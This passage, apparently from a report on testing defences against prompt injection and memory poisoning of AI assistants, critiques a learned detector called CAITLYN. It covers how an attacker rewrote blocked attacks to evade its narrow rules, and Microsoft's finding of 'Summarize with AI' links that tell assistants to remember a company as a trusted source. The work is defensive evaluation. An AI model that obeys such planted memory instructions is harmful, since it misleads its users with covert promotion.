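The test that produced this apparently large improvement seems to have included the 100 attacks CAITLYN learned from. The published rates include values such as 38.5%, which a test on 100 cases could not produce. A defence that blocked those 100 attacks and learned nothing else would also have roughly halved the success rate, so we can't tell from the overall figure how much CAITLYN learned about new attacks.

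A separate experiment kept the two groups apart. CAITLYN learned from one family of attacks at a time, and its detection rate on the held-out cases rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false alarms. The gain is real but much smaller than in the first experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second experiment measured detection without running an agent and produced different rules. The 30% may still overstate how well CAITLYN would detect unfamiliar attacks, since the held-out cases came from the same nine families as the practice cases. Testing on attacks from a held-out generator would be stricter.

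The gain may have been limited because the four rules kept in the first experiment were narrow, which Liang and colleagues describe as deliberate. The rules look for a single line of text within a certain range of lengths, along with other features that match the missed attacks exactly. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could easily evade such rules by rewriting the text.

The researchers tested this on 113 attacks that the improved defence had blocked. Fifty contained a fixed piece of text that the attacker could not change without losing the target. The attacker could see the rules and had up to five tries at rewriting each of the other 63. Of those 63, 38 got through. They fed these 38 back to CAITLYN. It then caught all of them, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

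The perfect score on those 38 attacks is weak evidence that the new rules would stop another attacker, because CAITLYN's acceptance test already requires each new rule to catch the examples it came from. A fairer test would let the attacker try again against the new rules.

The retailer can keep retired attacks in a separate set and run them after every change to check that old weaknesses have not returned. It should expect a score close to 100% and leave that score out of any claim about new attacks. The same applies to a curated case once the developers have seen it, and to further attacks from the same template.

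### Real incidents as a third source

Real attackers may not share the assumptions of the people who write scenarios or build generators. Microsoft (2026) reported an example in February. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers found buttons and links whose request also told the assistant to remember the company behind them as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

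Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were genuine businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some had probably used ready-made tools, which promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory" and can be as easy to install as a plugin. The researchers noticed the practice while investigating something else, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026).

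The report counts attempts but gives no success rate. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot.

A team that imagines its attackers as criminals might well have left this case out. A generator that discards obvious attacks would also have missed it, because all 50 requests contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations". These phrases put the requests in MPBench's class of explicit commands, which are among the attacks that detectors catch most easily.

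However, the finding that every request used such phrases may partly reflect how the researchers searched. Microsoft recommends that other companies search for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". If its own researchers searched for similar words, they would have missed a company that stated a flattering falsehood about itself without using them.

The retailer could turn the report into a curated case in which a supplier's product page tells a shopping assistant to remember the supplier's brand as the best choice. A generator could then produce variations of the request, including some without any of Microsoft's search words. These would show whether the defence detects the attack itself or only its usual vocabulary.

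Incident reports need to be sorted into demonstrations and real attacks before use. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* lists cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock as real-world incidents, but security researchers demonstrated both. Demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, whereas Microsoft's links show what somebody chose to do. Incident reports also cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so they will include too few subtle ones.

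The retailer can also use incidents to check the two-source estimate. If its defence has 30 weaknesses and it knows of 24, about eight in ten of the weaknesses that incidents reveal should already be on its list. The share should if anything be higher, because attackers tend to choose easy methods, which testers are also more likely to have found. If only three of the next ten are on the list, it is likely that the curated set and the generator miss the same kinds of weakness and that the true total is well above 30.
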